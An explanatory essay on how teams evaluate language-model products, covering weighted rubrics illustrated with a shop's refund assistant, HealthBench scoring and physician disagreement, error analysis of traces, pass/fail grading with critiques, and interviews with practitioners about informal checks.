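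Let *wⱼ* be the points for criterion *j*, and let *zⱼ* be 1 if the reply fits the description and 0 if it doesn't. A common formula divides the points the reply receives by the most it could have received:

score = Σ wⱼzⱼ / Σ max(wⱼ, 0).

The denominator is 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 30. Suppose the model writes: "I'm sorry your parcel arrived eight days late. Because of the delay you can still return order 4821, and we will refund the full £40. We have also added a £10 voucher to your account." This reply passes all five assertions. It receives 10 points for the reason, 8 for the decision and 4 for the apology, but loses 10 for the voucher, so it scores 12/30 = 0.40. Without the voucher it would score 22/30, or about 0.73, and adding return instructions as well would raise that to 28/30, or about 0.93.

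The developer can also see from the score what to fix. If a grader only marked the reply "not good enough", the developer would have to guess whether the problem was the voucher, the missing instructions or the tone.

### Setting a release threshold

A weighted sum lets good qualities make up for bad ones. A reply that meets every positive criterion but also offers the voucher scores 20/30, or 0.67, which is only slightly worse than a harmless reply that forgets to explain the return. If the shop considers unauthorised promises unacceptable, it needs a separate list of failures that no score can offset. An *acceptance criterion*, a condition the feature must meet before release, might then have three parts:

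- Every reply to 300 test messages passes the code assertions.
- At least 90% of the replies score 0.7 or more on their rubrics.
- No reply offers unauthorised compensation or reveals another customer's details.

The 90% figure applies to individual replies because a good average can include failures. A feature whose replies all score 0.8 has the same average as one that writes four perfect replies and a worthless one. Health benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, handle this differently. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional averages scores with partial credit, while PhysicianBench counts a case as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint. *ClinConsensus* (2026) falls between the two, with 30 criteria per case and no credit for a reply that falls below the cut-off of 10.

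The shop also has to allow for chance. If 270 of the 300 replies reach 0.7, the Wilson interval for the true pass rate extends down to about 86%. The shop would need 281 passes to be reasonably confident that the true rate is above 90%. Even if none of the 300 replies contains a forbidden failure, the true failure rate could be about 1%, which would mean 100 bad promises a month for a shop that answers 10,000 messages a month. This is a reason to check live replies for forbidden failures too, and not to let the feature issue vouchers.

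Chrome for Developers recommends arranging the checks in layers. Rule-based checks and judge models run automatically during development, larger test runs check for regressions, and people evaluate the output as an acceptance test. A team has to test separately whether a model can grade replies in place of the support lead.

### HealthBench as a large example

OpenAI applied this method to medicine in HealthBench, a benchmark released in 2025. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries. The benchmark contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and, according to *ClinConsensus*, 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Its themes include emergency referrals, asking for missing context and answering under uncertainty.

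*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. Physicians gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. A language model decides separately whether the reply meets each criterion. The points produce a score for the conversation, as in the refund example, and this score can be negative. The final result is the average of these scores, so a conversation with 30 criteria counts no more than one with five. A result below 0 becomes 0, and one above 1 becomes 1.

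Most of the criteria apply to only one conversation each. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. Of the 41,180 criteria, 85% were each written for a single conversation, and the rest came from a set of consensus criteria that many conversations share. About 30% described content that a reply should avoid. So the physicians mostly wrote down what a good answer to each conversation would contain, rather than applying one general definition of a good medical answer to all 5,000. This takes a lot of work but makes the criteria concrete.

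Even with written criteria, physicians often disagreed about whether a reply met them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, covering the 34 consensus criteria. Each case was one criterion applied to one reply, and nearly all cases had two graders. The graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two graders who marked "met" at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. The written criteria and the physicians' training together therefore removed a little over a third of the disagreement expected by chance. HealthBench's own agreement figures range from 55% to 75%.

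The analysis gives limited support to the idea that better wording would reduce disagreement. Criteria in more evaluative language did produce more disagreement, but the wording and length of the criteria, together with the length of the reply, explained only about 1% of the variation. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they graded, accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their marks. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation mattered more, multiplying the odds of a split by about two and a half, whereas real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Giving graders fuller information about each case, such as the delivery date in the shop example, therefore looks more promising than rewording the criteria. Even so, missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement came from particular combinations of criterion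 and reply that the researchers could not predict.

These results cover only the shared criteria, which are the most general ones. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a clinician-reviewed Japanese version, measured agreement between physicians on 911 criteria that more than one of them had graded. Agreement was 0.756, where 1 means identical verdicts.

### Newer versions and current scores

OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks that clinicians bring to a model, and it uses both benchmarks to measure the health answers in ChatGPT. Longer replies have more chances to meet positive criteria, so OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length. On the original benchmark, each 500 characters beyond 2,000 costs 2.99 points out of 100, and shorter replies gain points at the same rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these adjusted scores as of September 2026:

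| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

HealthBench Consensus uses only the shared criteria, and all three models meet nearly all of them. Criteria written for a specific case still distinguish between strong models, but general ones such as "recommends emergency care when necessary" no longer do. A shop that grades replies only on politeness and clarity will probably also find that strong models score about the same.

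The original HealthBench also barely distinguishes between models now. OpenAI believes the benchmark is approaching a noise ceiling, the point at which inconsistent grading hides any further improvement, and recommends the Professional version for new models. When that version appeared in April 2026, replies written by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-6 Astra scores 64.7. The comparison shows that models meet more of the listed criteria than physicians do, but not whether the higher-scoring answer would be better for a patient.

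Other groups have tried to reduce the work of writing criteria for every case. *Health-SCORE* (2026) took case-specific criteria from HealthBench, grouped those that expressed the same principle in different words, and had experts correct the groups, which produced 29 reusable criteria. A shop could do the same after writing rubrics for a few dozen messages. "Explains how to send the item back" probably belongs in every reply that grants a refund, whether the cause was a late parcel or a broken zip.

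### From a broad concept to a measurement

A team can write precise criteria and still measure the wrong thing. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of a kind that social scientists have worked on for decades. Nobody can observe democracy or ideology directly, and people disagree about what the words mean, but researchers still need to measure them. The paper adapts a framework from political science with four levels:

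1. The *background concept* is the full range of meanings that people attach to a term.
2. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition that connects the term to things people can observe.
3. The *measurement instruments* are the tools and procedures for measuring it, such as instructions for graders, scoring rules and classifiers.
4. The *measurements* are the resulting values.

The paper's main example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluators first choose which groups to cover, then look in linguistics and psychology for observable patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. They define the measurement as the number of times these patterns occur. After settling this definition, they decide whether linguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers should do the counting, and write instructions for them. Keeping the definition separate from the counting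 method lets people who know nothing about scoring software object to the definition. Disabled people might point out, for instance, that the list of patterns omits calling them "inspirational".

Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often build measurement instruments without first defining what they want to measure. Two widely used stereotype benchmarks relied on crowdworkers but defined "stereotype" only loosely. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counted, and could reach contradictory answers.

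The refund rubric has the same weakness, because the support lead wrote it without first defining a good reply. Suppose the lead now writes that a good refund reply gives the decision the policy requires, states the true reason for it and tells the customer what to do next. The rubric awards four points for an apology, which isn't in this definition. Either the definition is incomplete, because the shop also cares about how the customer feels, or the rubric measures something extra. Writing the definition exposes this mismatch, and the lead then has to change either the definition or the rubric.

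The framework also gives a team several ways to check whether its measurements are valid. The team can check whether the score correlates too strongly with something it should not measure, such as the length of the reply. It can also check whether the score predicts something outside the rubric, such as whether customers who received low-scoring replies complain more often. The team should also consider how using the score might change people's behaviour. A rubric that heavily penalises unauthorised compensation might make the shop's developers so cautious that the feature refuses refunds it should grant.

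The paper answers several objections from practitioners. Some already compare their scores with labelled examples, but the paper argues that this tests only one narrow kind of validity. Others say they have no time to consult social scientists. The paper's answer is that they can use the framework without doing so, though consulting social scientists is wise when the stakes are high. The paper supports its case with argument and examples, but does not test whether teams that follow the four levels end up with better products. It also acknowledges that evaluators often have to revise their initial definition because of practical problems.

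### Using a model to draft the definition

Writing such definitions takes time and expertise, which is one reason teams skip them. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can produce a first draft. The draft is a *concept spec*, a list of sentence patterns with gaps and the values that can fill them. For hate-based rhetoric, one pattern is text that refers to a *target group* and conveys a *hate expression* towards it. Values for the target group include religion and disability, and values for the hate expression include slurs and dehumanisation.

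The researchers tried two methods, both using OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model. In the first, they gave the model a description of the task and asked directly for a spec. In the second, they split the work among several agents. One wrote a literature report, others played a panel of experts who proposed examples over several rounds, and a final pair drafted and criticised the spec. For comparison, the researchers also converted a published definition of each concept into the same format.

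One expert then scored the three specs for hate-based rhetoric from 1 to 5, and another did the same for digital empathy:

| | Several agents | Direct request | Published definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-based rhetoric: clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: ease of measurement | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: level of detail | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Digital empathy: clarity | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Digital empathy: ease of measurement | 3 | 4 | 2 |
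| Digital empathy: level of detail | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The AI drafts were usually more detailed and easier to turn into measurements than the converted definitions, but mostly unclear. Inconsistency was the main problem. One draft included migration status among its target groups although its own definition of a target group didn't mention it. Another defined race and ethnicity as references to groups by race and ethnicity. One spec measured emotional support by searching for phrases such as "here for you", which is easy to do but gives a grader little help in understanding what support means. The elaborate method did not reliably produce better specs than the direct request. Its main advantage was that it left reports and discussions a reviewer could inspect.

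The study is small, and its two experts are also co-authors of the paper. The researchers did not test whether graders who used the drafts made better judgements. The published definitions were not written for this format, so their low scores are weak evidence of their quality. Newer models may be more consistent than o3.

The researchers also labelled the same texts with each pair of specs and measured how much knowing one set of labels reduced uncertainty about the other. For digital empathy, the reduction between the published definition and the AI drafts was only 12% to 17%, so the definitions divided up the concept in largely different ways. This would probably matter even with a better model, because a team that asks a model for a definition gets one of several possible definitions and still has to decide whether that is the one it wants.

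The shop could use a draft as a list of decisions to make. A model asked to define a good reply about a late parcel might list possible causes of the delay: a slow courier, a warehouse error, a wrong address, or a customer who was out when the courier came. The support lead's formula counts only the days between promised and actual arrival, so a customer who missed three delivery attempts would also get a longer deadline. The lead may never have intended that, and can now write a rule for it.

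## The case for finding criteria by reading outputs

The support lead could also have found the missed-delivery problem by reading replies. Suppose a customer misses the courier three times, asks for a refund on day 36, and gets one because the parcel arrived late. The lead reads the reply and objects, despite never having thought about missed deliveries.

Some practitioners think people discover most requirements by reading outputs. People rarely state a requirement that nobody around them breaks. Few support manuals tell staff not to greet a customer by the courier's name, because staff don't do that. A language model might, and people think of the rule only after they see it happen. On this view, the lead can't write a complete rubric before reading outputs, however much time the shop allows.

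### Criteria drift

*Criteria drift* is the change in a grader's criteria caused by grading outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, coined the term after watching practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps people turn their criteria into automatic checks. They describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. Even participants who graded some outputs before writing any criteria kept refining the criteria as they graded more, and went back to change earlier grades.

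Drift can also mean noticing an inconsistency in one's own grading. Hamel Husain, a consultant who helps companies test AI products, worked with the software company Honeycomb on a feature that turns plain English into database queries. Honeycomb's expert, Phillip Carter, graded the queries and read a model's critiques of them. Husain reports in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* that reading the critiques made Carter realise he had been judging some unusual cases inconsistently.

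More recently, in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), Chopra, Shankar and colleagues asked 12 people who use model graders at work to improve a model's scores on one of four tasks, such as ranking job applicants or emergency patients. The participants found their criteria gradually as they looked at scored examples, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" But they had only 25 minutes with a task the researchers had chosen, so some of this was probably just getting to know the data. A support lead who has handled refund requests for ten years would start with more criteria.

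A stronger claim is that writing a rubric first does harm, because reviewers then overlook whatever it omits. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested a similar idea. They invented data on the weight and daily steps of 1,786 people, gave some students three hypotheses to check, and asked the others only what they could conclude. A plot of the data showed a waving gorilla. Among 33 students, those without hypotheses had nearly five times the odds of finding it. A published critique, *The data-hypothesis relationship*, objects that spotting an irrelevant gorilla is hardly like making a scientific discovery.

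Examples from medicine are closer to grading. According to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, radiologists easily miss a guidewire left inside a patient when their attention is elsewhere, although it is obvious when they look for it. This supports reading some outputs without a list, but it also supports having a list, since an item for guidewires would make radiologists look for them.

### From traces to evals

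Husain and Shreya Shankar, a researcher at UC Berkeley, teach a procedure called *error analysis*, which means reading outputs to find out how a feature fails. Its purpose is to decide which *evals* to build. An eval is a repeatable measurement of one aspect of quality over a set of examples. The procedure in hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a collection of questions and answers from their course, goes roughly like this:

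1. **Collect about 100 varied traces.** A team without users can list the ways in which requests differ, such as the type of problem and the customer's mood, and have a model write a message for each combination. Running these messages through the feature can reveal a failure, but not how common it is among real customers.
2. **Read at least 30 without help and write free notes on what is wrong.** The reader should be a domain expert, someone with professional knowledge of the task. The notes describe problems and leave their causes for later. They include problems that aren't the model's fault, such as a shipping update without a tracking link because the software can't fetch one. If one mistake leads to others, noting the first is enough.
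3. **Group the notes into failure types.** A model can suggest groups, but a person has to check them. A model might file "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues", although they need different fixes.
4. **Count the failures of each type.**
5. **Read on until new traces add nothing.** From here an AI agent can search the remaining traces for similar failures, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion. Reading stops when new traces neither reveal a failure type nor change an existing one, which qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation.
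6. **Fix the easy problems, then write evals for important failures that persist.**

A person reads the first 30 traces without an agent because the agent's early guesses can bias the reader. Tools that help with later traces have improved. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes one that updates the failure types while a person annotates, checks earlier traces for each new type and picks the next trace to read.

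By counting failures of each type, a team can decide which to fix first. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) gives the example of Nurture Boss, which makes an assistant for apartment rentals. Three types of failure accounted for more than 60% of the assistant's problems. One was mishandling dates in requests such as booking a tour "two weeks from now". The team wrote tests for these requests and raised the success rate from 33% to 95%.

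The last step can need far more examples than the five steps before it. If code can detect a failure, a few passing and failing examples may be enough. If detecting it takes judgement, hamel.dev recommends labelling 100 to 200 examples for each failure type, ideally including at least 60 failures, so the team can adjust a judge model on some and test it on others. If a failure occurs in 5% of traces, finding 60 would mean reading about 1,200 random traces, so teams have to search for likely cases.

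These numbers are practitioners' advice, not experimental results. The page calls its advice "sharp opinions", and Husain and Shankar sell a course on the method. None of these accounts compares teams that read 30 traces with teams that read 10 or 300.

Using the earlier figures for late parcels, the formula for discovering missing requirements gives about a 72% chance that reading 100 random traces would reveal the problem. A varied sample might do better. The stopping rule can also stop the reading too early, because a failure that affects one trace in 20 has a 36% chance of not appearing in the next 20.

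### Six refund replies

Suppose the support lead reads six replies from the refund feature, which now uses the rule that extends the deadline for late parcels. When the shop grants a refund, it mails a returns label that takes three to five days to arrive.

| | Customer | Reply | Lead's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parcel 8 days late, writes on day 35 | Grants the refund if the customer posts the item by day 38 | Good |
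| 2 | Parcel on time, writes on day 41 | Refuses and explains the rule | Fine |
| 3 | Third message about a torn coat, day 20 | Grants the refund and thanks the customer for getting in touch | Reads as if she had never written before |
| 4 | Parcel 4 days late, writes on day 33 | Grants the refund if the customer posts the item by day 34 | The label won't have arrived by then |
| 5 | Wants a larger size, day 12 | Grants a refund | He asked for an exchange |
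| 6 | Parcel 10 days late, writes on day 39 | Grants the refund if the customer posts the item by day 40 | Impossible deadline again |

The lead approves the first reply, which makes the right decision. If it also gave the reason, apologised, explained the return and said when the money would arrive, it would pass all five assertions and score 30 out of 30 on the rubric. The lead doesn't think about the label until reading the fourth reply, which leaves the customer one day, and then goes back and fails the first reply because its label will arrive on day 38 at the earliest.

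The new criterion is that the customer must have enough time to do what the reply asks. Nobody had written it down, because the lead's formula gave a "last day for a refund" without separating the deadline for requesting a refund from the deadline for posting the item. The lead might now give customers 14 days from the label's arrival, which code can check. A careful colleague could have found the gap without reading any replies, by trying the formula on a few dates, but the fourth reply made it hard to miss.

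The other notes lead to different work. Fixing the third reply may require code that adds earlier messages to the prompt, while the fifth raises the question of whether the feature should handle exchanges at all. In an example from hamel.dev, the policy itself is the problem. A support agent passes refunds to a human, as instructed, and the team sees how much this frustrates customers only after reading some conversations. A rubric that checked whether the agent followed the policy would have passed all of those conversations.

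### Pass or fail, with a reason

Husain and Shankar advise the expert to pass or fail each output and write a critique explaining why. The lead's critique of the first reply might be, "Fail. The decision is right and the tone is kind, but the customer has to post the item before the label is likely to arrive." Husain recommends enough detail for a new employee to understand the verdict.

The main arguments against scoring replies from 1 to 5 are that graders disagree about what the numbers mean and that some choose the middle to avoid a hard decision. A company that collects these scores eventually has to decide which are high enough for release, so it ends up with a pass mark anyway. Pass/fail makes the expert draw that line while looking at a real reply. The expert's critique keeps the detail that a single verdict loses, and a team that wants to see gradual progress can use a checklist,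 such as five facts the reply should include.

Husain's examples show why the critique matters. One assistant cancels a flight without asking the customer to confirm, and passes because it did what the customer wanted. Another responds to a customer's login problem by suggesting a password reset, and fails because the answer was generic and it didn't check whether the account was locked. A different expert could easily reverse both verdicts. A colleague who saw only "pass" and "fail" would be unlikely to work out what standard the first expert had applied.

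Evidence is mixed on whether pass/fail verdicts are more consistent than three-level grades. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, replacing three grades with two raised agreement between people and judge models by about 20 percentage points. Some of that gain is automatic, because merging two grades removes any disagreement over which of the two applies. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models design software, pairs of model verdicts agreed 94.1% of the time with two options, only slightly more than the 92.3% with three.

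In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students' average scores agreed best with the models' on the 0 to 5 scale. The study did not test pass/fail scoring, but it cites earlier research in which people rated text more consistently on fine scales than on binary ones.

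hamel.dev's claim that detecting a difference takes more examples with 1-to-5 scores than with pass/fail judgments is also doubtful. If graders use the scale consistently, 1-to-5 scores usually require fewer examples, because turning a score into a pass or fail throws information away. The better argument for pass/fail is that a developer can act on "this failed because the label arrives too late" more easily than on a score of 3.

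### Generic metrics and evals written too early

Many testing tools come with ready-made scores for qualities such as helpfulness or coherence. Husain has seen teams celebrate a 10% rise in a "helpfulness score" while their users still struggled with basic tasks. The refund replies with impossible deadlines are polite and coherent and seem helpful, so they would probably score highly. Husain and Shankar accept such scores only as a way to find unusual traces for a person to read.

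They also advise against *eval-driven development*, in which a team writes evals before it builds the feature. Developers of ordinary software can often predict how a function will fail, but a model can go wrong in far more ways. The deeplearning.ai article *Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 1* makes the same case with a program that reads invoices. The program might get the due date, amount, currency or address wrong. A team can list these errors in advance, as the article does, but can't tell which ones its program will make. The article therefore recommends building a prototype first and examining its outputs by hand.

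Guessing the wrong criteria wastes work. *Case Study* (Husain, 2026) describes a lesson planner at Nova Escola, a Brazilian education non-profit whose platform has about a million monthly users. Lucas Machado Rocha wrote a rubric for the planner before doing any error analysis. Most of his criteria never showed up as failures, so his team had labelled data it did not need. The team also built an eval to catch lessons with two learning goals instead of one, then fixed the problem by changing the prompt.

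A team that reads outputs still needs a clear rubric. Nova Escola's two annotators agreed less often than chance would predict because the team hadn't defined a good lesson plan clearly enough. The team had to rewrite the rubric with its teaching experts and label the data again.

### The Rechat assistant

The best-documented product case is Lucy, an assistant for estate agents made by the software company Rechat. Lucy can search property listings, create contacts and write emails. *Building a Domain-Specific LLM Evaluation System* (2024), by Husain and Rechat's chief technology officer, Emil Sedgh, describes how the developers at first changed something, tried a few requests and went by whether Lucy seemed better. This produced quick progress and then stopped working. *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024) recounts that fixing one failure caused others, and that the prompt grew long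 and unwieldy as the team tried to cover every unusual case.

The team began turning the failures it saw into assertions. Lucy sometimes didn't send an email the user had asked for, or left a placeholder in a message where a name should have been. Code can catch the first failure by checking the record of actions for a successful send, and the second by searching the text for template marks. Another assertion looked for the long internal identifiers that the customer database attaches to each record. Rechat eventually had hundreds of these checks and kept updating them as users found new ways to make Lucy fail.

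Each feature also needed test requests. A model wrote pairs of instructions, one to create a contact and another to look that contact up, and the test failed unless the database returned exactly one match. People read traces and marked them good or bad to catch failures that code couldn't. Reviewers had been switching between the trace log and the customer database, so the team built a viewer that put the information on one screen.

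Sedgh reports that Lucy's success rate then rose rapidly, but gives no figure. Better prompts were not enough for some tasks, such as mixing text with buttons and other interface elements, or asking the user for missing details. Rechat fine-tuned the model for those tasks, training it further on examples chosen with the same tests and reviews.

Two people who worked on the product wrote this account, and they had no comparison team, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from reading traces. It also doesn't show that the team discovered every criterion by reading, since the prompt already told the model to hide internal identifiers before anyone wrote the assertion. Husain's 2024 essay treats assertions as the first level of testing and human review as the second, but his later advice puts reading first.

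### Limits a team knows in advance

Husain argues that these tests, unlike ordinary unit tests, don't all have to pass, because a team can decide which failures it will tolerate. Supporters of written criteria reply that a team has no right to tolerate some failures. The shop must not give one customer's address to another, refuse a refund that the law requires or break its contract with the company that handles its payments. It knows these rules before the feature produces any output, and waiting to see one broken can mean letting that happen to a customer.

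Reading outputs is also a poor way to find breaches the reader wouldn't recognise. A support lead who doesn't know consumer law could repeatedly approve the same unlawful refusal. Reading also misses rare failures. If one reply in 1,000 reveals somebody else's details, a random sample of 100 replies has less than a 10% chance of including one.

Reading outputs can narrow a reader's attention, much as a rubric can. A lead who has just read three replies with impossible deadlines may look for a fourth and miss a reply containing a stranger's address. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), domain experts and ordinary users refined their criteria and added new ones after seeing outputs, but some of their earlier themes became less prominent. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made certain criteria feel more relevant. They could not tell how far people's standards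 had changed and how far people were reacting to the particular outputs they saw.

Husain and Shankar accept part of this reply. They advise against early evals except for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like, such as never mentioning competitors. They also recommend *guardrails*, quick checks that run before the user sees the output, for serious and clear-cut failures such as leaking personal data. For a legal assistant, the advice on hamel.dev is to run an expensive check for disclosure of confidential information before every release, even if every example already passes.

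They do say that a team should trigger a failure at least once before building an eval for it. The usual method is *red-teaming*, or deliberately trying to make the feature misbehave. For example, someone at the shop could pose as a customer and ask where a neighbour's parcel went. This condition makes sense for a minor fault that would need an expensive judge model and 100 labelled examples, but less so for a leaked address, because an employee's failure to provoke a leak in one afternoon is little evidence that none will occur in 10,000 messages a month.

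## The case that some judgement cannot be written down

The support lead could say what was wrong with each bad reply among the six, and the developers could act on most of those notes. The lead might find it harder to explain what is wrong with a seventh reply. It grants the refund, gives the reason, apologises and leaves plenty of time to post the item, but the lead would not send it. The lead first says it is too smooth, then takes that back because the second reply was just as smooth and seemed fine. The lead rewrites it in a minute, and the rest of the support team prefer the new version.

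Some people think experts can recognise a good reply more reliably than they can explain what makes it good. If so, any list of criteria leaves out part of what the expert knows, even if it was written after reading hundreds of outputs. On this view, a team should keep the expert's verdict on the whole reply as a permanent test alongside any rubric.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called this *tacit knowledge*. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His example was recognising a face. Most people can pick out someone they know from a crowd of a thousand, but cannot say how. Polanyi argued that this is true even when a witness builds up a likeness from a police kit with pictures of different noses and mouths, because the witness still has to recognise the right nose and cannot say how.

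Like such a kit, a rubric helps the lead express judgements that would otherwise stay unspoken, but using it takes further judgement. Suppose the lead adds the criterion "acknowledges the customer's earlier messages" because of the woman who wrote three times about a torn coat. A reply that begins "I see this is your third message" meets the criterion but may sound like a reproach. The lead can add a rule against reproaches, but then somebody has to decide whether a given sentence is one. Each new criterion still leaves a judgement to make, though a smaller and often easier one, unless code can check it.

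Polanyi's other well-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), proves less than it seems to. A cyclist who leans at angle *θ* while riding at speed *v* stays balanced by turning in a circle of radius

r = v² / (g tan θ),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Cyclists roughly obey this rule without knowing it, and learning the formula does not teach anyone to ride. But the formula exists, and an engineer could use it to predict which riders will fall. Similarly, a test of refund replies does not have to reproduce the lead's thinking. It only has to reach the same verdicts, and the lead's failure to state a rule is weak evidence that nobody could find one.

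### Why teachers' grades don't match their criteria

University teachers have tried for decades to write down standards for essays, which makes grading a useful comparison. The education researcher Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argued that criteria fixed in advance cannot fully represent how a competent teacher judges complex work. He started from anomalies that teachers notice when marking, such as an essay that seems brilliant but earns an ordinary total across the separate criteria, or one that does well on every criterion but is mediocre as a whole. Some teachers then adjust the separate marks until the total matches the grade they had in mind.

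Sadler's explanation is that the pool of relevant criteria is large and the criteria overlap. A teacher attends to a few of them at a time and considers the others only when something in an essay makes them relevant. For example, teachers don't usually think to list "does not change the subject halfway through" until they read an essay that changes the subject. The teacher must then either penalise the essay, which breaks the agreement with students about what would count, or ignore the fault and give a grade the teacher thinks is wrong. According to the blog post *Problems with grading rubrics for complex assignments*, Sadler also worried that preset criteria narrow students' attention when they judge work.

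Sadler, in notes for a keynote talk, contrasts two ways of evaluating complex work. In an *analytic* judgement, the judge applies several criteria specified beforehand. In a *holistic* judgement, the judge first reaches a verdict on the whole and then explains the reasons for it. Sadler considers the theory behind the analytic approach weak. He thinks a teacher can usually explain a particular grade afterwards, but that the reasons for one essay's grade will not be a complete list of criteria for the next essay. This claim is more modest than Polanyi's and easier to defend. It is also close to the advice to give each reply a pass or fail and then write a critique.

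Holistic grading still needs standards. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* describes a spectrum from impressions formed without any standard, through holistic and analytic marking, to counting errors. It calls purely impressionistic scoring largely discredited. Holistic markers can refer to written descriptions of each grade and to example essays. The shop could likewise keep a folder of replies the lead has approved.

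Explicit criteria also help people who have not yet absorbed the unwritten ones. The University of Sydney's *Rubrics* cites a meta-analysis that found that rubrics moderately improved students' performance, and suggests that first-generation students gain most from explicit expectations. A support agent in their first week at the shop is in a similar position. However, this evidence is about learning, and people can learn well from a rubric even if it is an imperfect tool for grading.

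### How 19 practitioners judge their products

Product teams also rely on overall impressions. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build or evaluate products that contain language models. They included researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and marketers, in organisations from tiny start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. Most worked with models they reached through a provider and could not retrain. The researchers grouped what these people did into ten practices:

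| Practice | Described by |
|---|---|
| Informal first checks ("vibe checks") | 12 |
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with domain experts throughout development | 15 |
| Automated tests | 13 |
| Turning broad ideas of quality into specific ones | 14 |
| Choosing practical metrics | 14 |
| Turning improvised methods into reusable ones | 11 |
| Agreeing within the organisation on what to evaluate | 13 |
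| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |
| Arguing for time and money for evaluation | 10 |

A *vibe check* is an unstructured trial in which somebody uses the feature and sees how it seems. One participant called such checks "irreplaceable", and another said the most important evaluation was "just individual designer vibing". They are valuable because they can catch problems that formal metrics miss. For example, some of OpenAI's testers felt that a 2025 update to GPT-4o was slightly off, although its measured results looked good.

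Only three participants could describe at all clearly what they did during a vibe check, as Polanyi would have predicted. But some of those who tried could explain much of their judgement. The maker of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked whether each line sounded like a real person speaking, and recorded a mark out of ten in a large spreadsheet. She still considered the result "based on vibes". A researcher at an educational company kept a list of the qualities behind his likes and dislikes, and gave it to a model as criteria. He wanted the model to point to specific strengths and weaknesses, and made the final decision himself.

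Watching users can also show that the expert's impression is wrong. One participant described test sessions in which the model did something only roughly related to the user's request. The technical staff thought it was a bug, but the user was delighted. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are less informative, and a participant who worked on legal research said that a thumbs-down doesn't show which of several things went wrong.

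### Results that don't lead to a repair

The most common complaint, from 17 of the 19, was that they collected evaluation results but did not know how to use them to improve the product. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the *results-actionability gap* and give two reasons for it.

Some results are too vague to act on. A young Black woman who tried one team's chatbot said it seemed patronising. The team believed her, but could not tell whether to change the tone, the persona, the reply length or the order of the conversation. Other results are specific but have too many possible causes. A low score might come from the prompt, the model, the temperature setting or the documents the search step retrieved. One participant asked what the team would do about a groundedness score of 0.5 (groundedness is whether an answer is supported by the documents it draws on), and the only plan was to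 watch for trends. Another said his team sometimes found it easier to start again.

The researchers suggest planning evaluation from the start, recording what the team learns from each check, and changing one thing at a time. For each component, a team could write down the most likely failure, how they would notice it, and what they could adjust.

This finding weakens the case for vibe checks as well as scores. A vibe check produces verdicts on a whole output, such as "patronising". An expert's impression can reliably show that something is wrong but still be a poor guide to fixing it. The lead's rewrite of the seventh reply has the same problem, because the developer can't work out from one improved reply how to change the prompt.

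### Are vibe checks a necessary adaptation?

Earlier researchers mostly treated heavy reliance on manual checks as a burden, or as a phase that would end when better metrics arrived. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks may be a necessary adaptation to language models, and that researchers should help teams make them more systematic instead of trying to replace them. They point out that the same reliance appears in studies of different organisations, including one from before the boom in language models that began in 2022. They also name four features of the work that push teams towards interpretation:

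- Providers build models for general use, so a good benchmark result says little about a particular product, and the team can't retrain the model.
- Outputs vary, no reference answer exists, and users can reasonably disagree about what is correct.
- Familiar metrics no longer point to a repair. In older machine-learning systems, an alert that the incoming data had changed told the team to retrain.
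- New evaluation tools take longer to learn than they seem to be worth, so people fall back on spreadsheets.

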